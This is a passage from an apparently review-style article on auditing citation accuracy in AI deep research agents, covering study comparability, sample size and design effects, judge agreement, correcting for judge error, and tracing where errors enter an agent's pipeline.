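The evidence is against auditing a report by checking only whether its conclusions are correct. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 on judging whether flaws in a trial's design or conduct could have biased its results, a standard task in medical reviewing. The models assessed 97 trials from a Cochrane review of mental health programs, answering a fixed set of questions about each trial and explaining every answer.

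To check an answer, the researchers cut the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters and used a keyword search to find the five that best matched the question, the answer and the explanation. GPT-5 then judged whether the passages supported the answer, contradicted it or did not settle it, or whether the matter was out of scope. It had to quote the trial report for each judgment.

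When the grades were reduced to two levels, GPT-5 and o3-mini agreed with the human reviewers on every overall verdict. On the five types of bias, the three models agreed with the reviewers 78% to 98% of the time. But the judge found support in the trial report for only 60% to 65% of the answers, so the models were often right for reasons it could not find there.

Part of this gap comes from the method. When Liang and colleagues gave the judge one passage instead of five, support fell sharply, so some of the missing evidence was probably in passages that the search did not return. Some correct answers are also hard to support with a quotation. For example, no single passage can show that a trial report never explains how the researchers concealed the treatment assignments. The 35% or so without support is therefore better read as an upper estimate of unfounded answers. It also applies to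 explanations of single trials rather than citations in a long report.

Agents that cite sources can also reach a correct verdict but cite evidence that doesn't support it. In one case in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), Google's Gemma model correctly labeled a claim about how reactive oxygen molecules contribute to nerve cell death as supported by the literature, but the sentence it cited is about how such molecules help sense the size of microbes.

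### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 general research questions. Each time a sentence cited a source, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The contrast was clearest for GPT-5.4. Essentially all of its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed the fact check.

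The three openly available models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their fact-check scores of 24% to 51% come from relatively few reports.

Onweller and colleagues then limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches and page visits, and repeated the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
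| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42%. This figure is in percentage points and averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 with a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Its score then changed little until the last step, when it dropped another 20 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score declined gradually and was nearly level from 50 calls on. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout for both models.

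Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, suggesting that a model combining many pages is more likely to mix up which page each fact came from. This is plausible and fits the handover problem described earlier, but the experiment varied only the number of calls and did not test the cause.

A related possibility is that an agent with limited room for text sees less of each page when it retrieves 50 pages than when it retrieves five. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small agent designed for personal computers and varied how much of each source it could read. With more text per source, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Even when the researchers supplied the correct sources, more text raised the share from 0.37 to 0.58, so having the right paper was not enough. If this holds for larger models, an agent could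 search widely without losing accuracy as long as it read enough of each page.

The scoring rules may also cause some of the fall. Deeper research probably leads to more sentences that combine several sources. Onweller and colleagues judged each citation alone, with a yes or a no, so a sentence built from three pages can fail three times even if the pages together support all of it. Under their backward rule, a page cited once at the end of four sentences has to support all four, although the citation may be meant only for the last. Longer and denser paragraphs would lower the score under both rules, even with no change in how well the model reads.

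Citation density may also matter outside this test. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, found that reports with richer evidence tended to have less trustworthy citations, and it suggests denser citation as one possible explanation. It also warns against concluding that fewer citations are better, since a legal report needs enough authorities. Biomedical reports likewise need enough sources to support their claims.

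Some of the steepest changes could be due to chance, because an agent allowed only two calls can't cite many pages. The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5, though larger counts fit too. GPT-5.4's 16.7% at the highest limit is hard to reconcile with the main test. Commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in that test, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it did in the second experiment at any limit above two.

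However, a system can search more and also cite more accurately. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's deep research agent with o3, the model it runs on, which they equipped with ordinary search and at most five tool calls. The agent's reports contained more than five times as many cited statements, and 79% of these matched their sources, compared with 31% for o3. The figure was 73% for Google's agent and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. The extra searching may not explain these gains, because the agents differ from the plain models in other ways too. Li and colleagues suspect, for example, that OpenAI's agent has a separate writing stage.

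The decline in Claude Opus 4.6 is probably real, since it is steady over several steps, but the average of 42 points is a poor predictor of how much another agent would decline. A better test would judge each claim against all of its cited sources at once and hold report length constant. Until someone runs that test, auditors comparing two agents should at least give them the same search limit.

### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

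The audits differ too much in what they count for us to compare their results directly and conclude, for example, that OpenAI's agent at 79% cites twice as well as DeepSeek-V4 at 41%.

| Audit | Unit | Text given to the judge | What counts as support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Statement in a short medical answer | Web pages of all sources in the answer | Any one source backs it | 69% for GPT-4 with search |
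| Jeong | Citation that resolves | Title and abstract | Full support, with partial support separate | 37% full, 47% partial |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairing of a sentence with a citation | Content of the cited page | Yes or no, and uncertain means no | 39–77% for commercial models |
| Li and colleagues | Statement with a citation | Most relevant passage of the cited page | Statement agrees with the passage | 79% and 73% for two agents |
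| Liang and colleagues | Answer about a trial's risk of bias | Five passages of the trial report | Judge finds support in the passages | 60–65% |

The rule for scoring partial support can affect results more than the choice of system does. In Jeong's audit, the same citations, assessed by the same judge, score 37% or 84% depending on how partial support is scored. That 47-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' test. The audits also use different denominators. Wu and colleagues count statements without a source as failures, while Jeong looks only at citations, so an agent that leaves its hardest claims uncited would lose points for them only in Wu and colleagues' audit.

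The questions also differ. Under the same rules, GPT-4 with search did more than twice as well on Mayo Clinic questions as on Reddit questions. Jeong's questions have no settled answer, and a paper can more easily support a statement of established fact than a statement about an open problem.

Studies of citation quality define the same terms differently. Li and colleagues based their test questions on published survey articles, and by "recall" they mean the share of a survey's references that the agent also cited. Their recall of 0.033 for OpenAI's agent is therefore not comparable with the 65% of the migraine report. The surveys cite 153 works on average and the agent cited about ten, so it could not have scored much above 0.06. The "precision" of 0.385 that they report is the share of the agent's references that appear in the survey, which does not measure whether a source supports a claim.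 The DeepTRACE audit uses another definition for the 40% to 80% citation accuracy it reports for other systems.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, because every system answers the same questions and is scored by the same rules. Jeong's two judges disagreed about the rates but ranked the three models in the same order. Auditors should publish the counts of full, partial and absent support, along with the number of uncited claims, so that others can recompute recall and precision under a different rule.

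## Making the measured error rate trustworthy: questions, sample size and judges

Even if an auditor applies one scoring rule consistently, the error rate measured for the same agent can vary widely depending on which questions the agent answers, how many reports the auditor checks, and how often the judge is wrong.

### Settled, contested and open questions

A settled question, such as whether doctors use mercaptopurine to keep Crohn's disease in remission, has an accepted answer. It tests whether the agent finds that answer and cites a source for it. Credible studies disagree on a contested question, so the report also has to present both sides. An open question has no answer yet, and a good report has to state this and cite what researchers do know.

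Jeong argues that settled questions can hide citation errors, because a model can reproduce the expected source without checking that it supports the claim. Exam-style questions also no longer distinguish the models. Six openly available models scored between 89.9% and 93.8% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, but solved between 3.5% and 26.6% of OpenBioRQ's hardest questions. Jeong chose those questions because three of the six models had failed them, which partly explains the low scores. But the three models not used in the selection still scored between 3.5% and 26.1%.

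The mix of questions can change an agent's overall error rate even when the agent stays the same. An auditor who uses several kinds of questions should report an error rate for each kind.

### How OpenBioRQ chose its questions

OpenBioRQ has 12,553 questions. Jeong drew 6,648 from papers and trial registries, and the other 5,905 from organizations that publish lists of unanswered questions, such as NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England.

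A language model extracted the questions, and a second pass rewrote them so that they made sense on their own. For example, the fragment "the pathophysiology of PSVD remains unclear" became a question about the mechanism behind portosinusoidal vascular disorder, a liver disease. In a check of 500 questions, rewriting raised the share that a reader could understand without the source from 51.6% to 85.4%, but the share was only 75% among questions from expert bodies. If an agent has to guess what a question means, some of its errors will result from the unclear wording.

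Jeong first had a model use each source's description of a question to decide whether the question was still open. The model labeled none as answered, since a paper that raises a question naturally presents it as open. The replacement method uses later evidence. A program collects papers that cite the source, or checks whether a registered trial has finished and posted results. A model then decides from this material alone and must cite it. This changed 56.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 questions.

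Jeong then audited the 657 hardest questions and found none that later evidence had resolved. This finding is limited because the audit cannot detect questions that a review article or guideline has settled in its text, and Jeong did not measure how many it misses. Only 174 of the 657 questions have a detailed model judgment on record. Later research may also answer questions that are still open, so each "open" label needs a date.

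The 657 questions are those that all three of Jeong's reference models failed, scoring less than half the points on a checklist. When Jeong reran the models with the randomness in their word choice set to zero, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% of the questions. Jeong kept the 423 that all three still failed and called them the frozen core.

The frozen core was not stable either. When Jeong repeated the run five days later with the same settings, 46.5% of the questions close to the pass mark changed from fail to pass, as did 17 of 49 (34.7%) that had looked like clearer failures. At least 77 of the 423 questions no longer belonged in the core. Jeong withdrew an earlier estimate that 85.8% would stay in it, and attributes the instability to changes in the live databases and erratic tool use. Selecting questions by failure on a single run probably contributed too, because some of those failures will have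 been bad luck.

Comparisons between models were more reliable. On the 346 questions with no recorded change, three leading commercial agents ranked in the same order as on all 423, though they scored about four to five points lower. Jeong now publishes the 423 questions as a fixed list, with the database responses each model received.

The citation audit used a wider set of questions, so this instability does not affect it. But its error rates cover only answers that cite sources. On 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 cited sources in 38.5% of its answers, Qwen3.6 in 23.9% and GLM-5.1 in 3.9%.

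### Why 600 claims can count as 154

Claims from one report are not independent because they come from the same searches and often the same few papers. An agent that misreads one important trial may repeat the mistake in five sentences, and an auditor who has checked one of them learns little from checking the other four.

Statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of AI systems:

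design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of claims ÷ design effect

Here m is the average number of claims per report, and ρ is the within-report correlation, which is 0 if claims from the same report are no more alike than claims from different reports, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

Suppose an auditor checks 30 claims in each of 20 reports and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same report. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 600 claims give about as much information as 154 independent ones. If 16% of the claims fail, the 95% margin of error is 5.8 points either way, rather than the 2.9 points that the usual formula gives for 600 independent claims.

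Spreading the same work over more reports helps a lot.

| Reports | Claims checked in each | Effective sample size | 95% margin around 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 154 | ±5.8 points |
| 60 | 10 | 316 | ±4.0 points |
| 200 | 3 | 500 | ±3.2 points |
| 20 | No limit | At most 200 | At least ±5.1 points |

The last row shows that an auditor with 20 reports cannot get the margin below about five points, however many claims each report contains.

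The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and an auditor should estimate it from the verdicts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, measured correlations near 0.9 among questions built from the same rule. At 0.9, the 600 claims would count as only 22 independent claims, and the margin would be about 15 points. Claims in a report are probably less alike than variants of one question.

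In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Miller calculates the error directly from the scores, without assuming how strongly scores within a group are correlated, but this method tends to understate the error when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and estimates that with 11 to 20 groups, as in an audit of 20 reports, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

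To compare two agents, the auditor should give both the same questions and analyze the difference on each one, as Miller recommends. If each agent's error rate has a margin of 5.8 points, the margin on their difference is 8.2 points when they answer separate questions. It is only 5.8 points when they answer the same questions and their per-question error rates have a correlation of 0.5.

### How far judges agree

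A larger sample will not correct a judge's mistakes. With Jeong's main judge, the rate of wrong-paper citations was 15.9% (95% interval 14.9% to 17.0%). This interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats all 4,649 citations as independent, but the second judge's rate of 10.6% is still far outside it. The choice of judge therefore adds more uncertainty than sampling does.

Auditors usually report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

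kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If one judge rejects 16% of citations and another approves everything, they agree 84% of the time, but kappa is 0.

Across 118 citations, Jeong's two model judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus, reached a kappa of 0.755 on whether the cited paper was the wrong one. They agreed much less with the non-expert annotator who had rejected the vaccine citation, with a kappa of 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus. The annotator checked 50 citations and marked six as wrong. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 of the 50 as wrong and Opus 11, and each had marked five of the annotator's six. Jeong had deliberately included many disputed citations, so these counts are not estimates of the overall error rate.

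Jeong sees two possible explanations. The models may be too quick to reject borderline citations, in which case the true rate is below 15.9%. Or the annotator may have accepted on-topic papers that did not establish the claim, in which case an expert would find more errors. Jeong has not yet run the study with medical experts that could settle this.

Model judges can also be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human annotators on reports about computer science. On the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time about citation recall and 75% about citation precision, and the model was usually more lenient. In a related test, the annotators and the model compared pairs of reports on citation recall. They agreed 63% of the time when the questions were near the annotators' fields, and 53% when the annotators had written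 the questions about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well expect more specific support. This slightly favors Jeong's second explanation, but the two percentages come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the drop could be due to chance.

Medical experts do not fully agree with one another either. *MedCite* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.83 between annotators on whether sources support a statement, and 0.66 on whether each citation does. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two people and two models rated answers about biomedical claims. At least three of the four gave the same rating for evidence support in only 45% of cases. The researchers based their main results on items where the two people agreed, and did not use a model to break ties.

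An agreement rate means little unless readers know what the judge's ratings were compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One of these judges agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

The auditor also has to test the judge on the kind of text it will assess. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of disaster reports, one judge's agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.762 on reports written by professionals but 0.470 on reports written by a model. Running the same judge repeatedly adds little information, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings from one model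 were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Faults in the judge's input can affect the measured error rate as much as faults in its judgment. In Jeong's audit, giving the judge full texts instead of abstracts barely changed the rate, but 11% of the extracted claims were only reference fragments. Once Jeong extracted the real claims, only 20.4% of the citations for these claims proved wrong. If the judge had rejected every fragment and Jeong had not noticed, the overall error rate would have been about 25% instead of 16%.

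### Experts also miss errors

Having experts label every claim would not solve the problem. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Each wrote research questions in their own specialty and labeled claims from three of the reports deep research agents produced in response. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, 120 with a planted error and 23 narrow claims that they had checked against the cited source.

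Working alone, the specialists labeled 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%) correctly. At least 33 of their 56 mistakes must have been on claims with planted errors, because only 23 of the hidden claims had none. The students knew that the test contained hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The task was broader than checking citations, because a claim counted as supported only if the wider literature backed it. Checking a difficult claim could take hours. An expert who only has to read one cited paper may do better.

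Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called audit-then-score. The experts' labels, with their reasons, form the first version of the answer key. A verification agent then judges the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the key. An expert compares the two arguments and changes the label if the agent's is stronger. The researchers then score the agent against the revised key.

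They ran this with three increasingly strong agents. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

According to the published percentages, in the first round the expert was wrong and the agent right on 40 claims, and the expert switched on 32 of them. The expert was right and the agent wrong on 23 claims, and the expert kept the right answer on 19. On the 16 claims that both got wrong, no expert found the right answer.

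No comparison group reread the claims without an agent's help, so part of the gain could come from the extra time. The 16 shared mistakes suggest that rereading alone achieved little, though they may have been the hardest claims. The method can miss such mistakes because it sends only disagreements to the expert. An auditor who uses it should also review a random sample of the claims on which judge and expert agree.

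The project took more than 400 expert hours. On the test claims, the first labeling used 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audit rounds used the rest, as the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 182. Reviewing only some of the disagreements would save more time. In a simulation, final accuracy was 89.5% when three quarters of them were reviewed in each round, compared with 76.2% when a quarter were.

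Huang and colleagues' verification agent, running on GPT-4.1, matched the final answer key on 83.4% of claims and cost about $1.16 per claim. The best competing system matched it on 69.1%. The comparison may favor their agent, because the experts had revised the key after reading the agent's arguments.

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, compared manual and automated checking on a single medical answer. In it, GPT-4o advised a hypothetical woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. Three pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes to check the answer. They identified 16 claims and rated 13 as true and three as mostly true. GPT-4o checked its own answer in 42 seconds, found 13 claims and rated them all true. Ryan and colleagues reported 86% agreement between GPT-4o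 and the pharmacists.

The most important problem was that the answer contradicted itself. Its early advice was to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but its conclusion was to stop immediately, which the pharmacists considered correct. GPT-4o missed the contradiction even when the researchers asked it to look for inconsistencies. A judge that reads claims one at a time would probably miss it too, because it doesn't compare them.

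GPT-4o matched the pharmacists on all 20 separate statements about drugs, and OpenBioLLM-70B matched them on 19. Short statements like these are much easier to check than a research report. The models are also old, so the speed and accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the measured error rate with a formula from disease screening. Sensitivity is the share of bad citations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good citations that it passes.

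true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 15.9% of citations. The true error rate is (0.159 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.109 ÷ 0.75, or 14.5%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the true error rate is 0.059 ÷ 0.70, or 8.4%. These sensitivity and specificity values are hypothetical because nobody has measured the accuracy of Jeong's judges against medical experts.

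When most citations are good, a small change in a judge's specificity can greatly change the measured error rate. If 84 of 1,000 citations are bad, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 correctly flags 67 of them and wrongly flags 92 of the 916 good ones, so more than half of the 159 flagged citations are false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 16% of good citations would report an error rate of about 16% for an agent that made no errors.

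The correction can also raise the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, its two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of 20%. An observed rate of 57% would mean a true rate of about 69%.

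To estimate the judge's accuracy, the auditor needs experts to label a sample of the same citations. This adds uncertainty of its own, which Lee and colleagues include in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/g + r² × se(1 − se)/b] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, r the corrected rate, n the number of claims judged, and se and sp the sensitivity and specificity. The experts labeled g good citations and b bad ones. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly.)

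In the 14.5% example, the 600 claims come from 20 reports, so the effective sample size is 154. If experts labeled 200 citations and found 170 good and 30 bad, the 95% margin would be about nine points, putting the true rate between roughly 5% and 24%. Judging more claims would narrow this range only to a limited extent. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the auditor needs about 200 expert labels to get an interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited judged items. They recommend starting with about ten good and ten bad items, then labeling more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

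*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same point. On labeled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. To get an interval, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time resampling their 82 papers with replacement and redrawing the judge's accuracy. Because they resampled whole papers, the interval accounts for similarity between pairs from the same paper. An auditor can resample whole reports in the same way.

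The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on everything it assesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two model judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of each judge's accuracy put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. The intervals for all these differences excluded zero, so each wrong result looked statistically secure.

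To compare agents, the auditor therefore needs expert labels for each agent's reports. Fiedler also recommends checking the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before using the formula. It was only 0.09 and 0.18 for the two judges on Gemma's biology answers. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates, so the auditor should then make a weaker claim.

### What to record and publish

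Some of what an audit needs is impossible to recover later, because databases change and companies replace their models. The auditor should save and publish:

- The exact questions, how the auditor chose them, whether each was settled, contested or open, and the date of that judgment.
- The full reports, with the name and version of each agent, its settings, the date of each run, and the search results it received. Jeong saved the tool responses but only summaries of the evidence that questions were still open, so nobody can exactly repeat that check.
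- The number of reports as well as the number of claims, how the auditor sampled the claims, and a margin that allows for claims from the same report being alike.
- Each claim as the judge received it, the text of the source that the judge read, and the verdict.
- The judge's name, version and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with the number of expert labels behind them.
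- The experts' qualifications, their individual labels, and the cases on which they disagreed.
- The raw error rate beside the corrected one, and a version number for the labels, so that readers can tell which rates a later correction affects.

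## Finding the step where the error entered, and repairing it

An error rate measures how often an agent's citations fail, but to fix the agent, a developer also needs to know which step causes the failures. Comparing the finished report with the cited papers won't identify that step, because an agent can read every paper correctly and still write a wrong report.

Suppose an agent writing about the new migraine drug reads two papers. One is a trial in which the drug cut migraine days by 4.2 a month in adults. The other is a safety study of adults and adolescents, in which 3% of patients stopped treatment because of side effects. The agent's notes on both papers are accurate, but its report states that the drug cut migraine days by 4.2 a month in adults and adolescents. The number comes from one note and the population from the other, and neither paper supports the combination. Metropolitansky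 and Larson (2025) point out in *VeriTrail* that each additional writing step gives errors another chance to arise and spread.

### Testing each component against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues test each component of an agent separately. They assume that its input was accurate and correctly cited, and check only whether the component passed it on properly. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, examines one sentence at a time.

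Suppose the orchestrator, which assembles the report, writes: "The drug cut migraine days by 4.2 a month in adults, and 3% of patients in a safety study stopped treatment because of side effects [1][2]." Reference 1 is the trial and reference 2 is the safety study. The judge works through five steps:

1. It copies every passage in the orchestrator's inputs that supports the sentence, and software confirms that the copied words really appear there. If the passages together don't support the whole sentence, the verdict is *hallucination*. This would happen if no note mentioned the 3%.
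2. It identifies which references belong to each passage.
3. It discards passages without a reference and tests the sentence again. If the 3% came from an uncited note, the sentence now fails, and the verdict is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It identifies which references belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the verdict is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the passages whose references all appear in the sentence, and tests once more. If the sentence cited only the trial, the note on the safety study would drop out and the 3% would lose its support. The verdict would be *insufficient citations*.

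The sentence passes all five steps but could still be wrong, because the researcher, the component that writes the notes, might have misread 2.4 days as 4.2. Hirsch and colleagues therefore trace errors backward. They start with the sentences in the final report that their cited sources don't support, and test the orchestrator on each one. If the orchestrator passes, they follow the supporting passages to the component that wrote them and test that component. The trace ends when they find an error or reach an original web page.

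One error began in a search tool's summary, which described a nonexistent US Space Force plan to share tracking data. The researcher copied the plan into a note with links to real articles, and the orchestrator summarized the note correctly and kept the links. In another case, a researcher made up a procedure for a cloud computing service. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague recommendation, which made the error harder to spot.

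Metropolitansky and Larson had already developed a method that traces claims backward without checking citations. It compares a claim with the text used to write the final answer, then with the text from which that was produced, and so on. If the agent's notes support the claim but the underlying pages don't, the error probably entered when the agent wrote the notes. The method caught 71% of unsupported claims in book summaries and 56% in answers about the news. A stricter setting caught 87% and 90%, but about half of the claims it flagged were supported.

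### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues applied their method to AI-Q (from Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026. They used 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component from each task. The tasks ranged from pension funds to space policy but were not biomedical, so the error rates may differ for agents that search PubMed.

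To validate the method, two people labeled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the human labels for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), while the first two annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.71. Nobody checked complete traces by hand. A trace through two components needs two correct tests, and if each were right 76% of the time independently, both would be right 58% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a trace depends mainly on whether a component passed or failed, which is easier to judge than the exact type of error.

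The table shows the share of sampled sentences or snippets that contained a mistake.

| Task of the component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing several pages together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
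| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components mostly handled single documents well, and problems began when they had to combine several. MS-Agent is the best evidence for this because it used its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, to summarize single pages and a stronger one, GPT-5 mini, for the notes and chapters. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a summary of one page has only one possible source and cannot lose a citation.

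In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The method traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator. AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researcher, but it caused far more of the errors in the final report. One reason is that the orchestrator writes every sentence of the report, while many of the researcher's faulty sentences are never included.

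Tracing errors backward also adds to the orchestrator's share of the blame. Hirsch and colleagues start at the end and stop at the first faulty component they meet. If a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops its reference, only the orchestrator is blamed. A perfect orchestrator would therefore eliminate less than 84.7% of AI-Q's errors. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies the same kind of problem, instead looks for the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for a failure.

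About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout. Hirsch and colleagues suspect this is the cause, but they did not test the system with a stronger model.

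A larger study, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also found that the late stages are risky. Experts marked the harmful errors in 2,790 agent runs. Relative to how often each stage occurred, errors were much more common in decisions and final writing than in searching. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% still contained an error.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can find the first error automatically. On 1,000 selected runs, a model that just read the log found the error 10% to 16% of the time. With the researchers' auditing tool, it found the error 20% to 24% of the time. A developer should therefore treat an automatic verdict as a suggestion about which part of the log to read first.

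Commercial agents reveal less, so Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the steps of five of them from what the products display. Their paper, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, also covers one open-source agent. They selected 100 tasks for causing errors, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. Between 10% and 15% of each agent's claims had no support in anything it had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% were supported by a retrieved document, but the agent cited a different one that didn't support them.

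### Changing what the writer receives

Hirsch and colleagues tested two small repairs to AI-Q separately, using 50 tasks. The first added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding it to use uncited information. The second replaced the researcher's notes with the raw snippets from the pages those notes cited.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
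| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |
| Raw snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |

Both repairs raised recall by about five points without noticeably changing the overall quality of the reports. But the gain is only slightly larger than the standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A task-by-task comparison would be more conclusive.

Forbidding uncited information mainly reduced sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. The rule cannot catch a false statement, such as the one about the Space Force plan, in a note that has a citation. Using raw snippets avoids the researcher's mistakes, but the orchestrator can still combine two accurate snippets wrongly, as in the sentence about adults and adolescents. A snippet may also omit the part of the paper that limits the finding.

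Another option is to check each finding before later steps build on it. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a research agent that does this and also checks that sources are properly attached. Turning the checks on raised the agent's score from 57.3% to 73.3% on one set of 150 questions, and by less on two other sets. Some of the improvement came from extra research that the checks prompted. With the checks on, the agent's models read more than twice as much text on the first set and about six times as much on one of the others. Checks at this stage cannot catch mistakes made later, when the agent writes the answer.

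### Correcting the answer claim by claim

An agent can also check its answer after writing it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 215 medical questions, most of them about cancer. The study used GPT-4o with a fixed collection of medical guidelines, not a deep research agent. The model answered each question from the guidelines, then split its answer into "atomic facts" (typically seven), the smallest statements that can be checked separately.

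For each fact, the system retrieved seven guideline passages, and GPT-4o judged whether the fact was true. The system rewrote any fact judged false and checked it again, up to three times, before revising the whole answer. Medical experts then graded the verdicts and the revised answers.

| Questions | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
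| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

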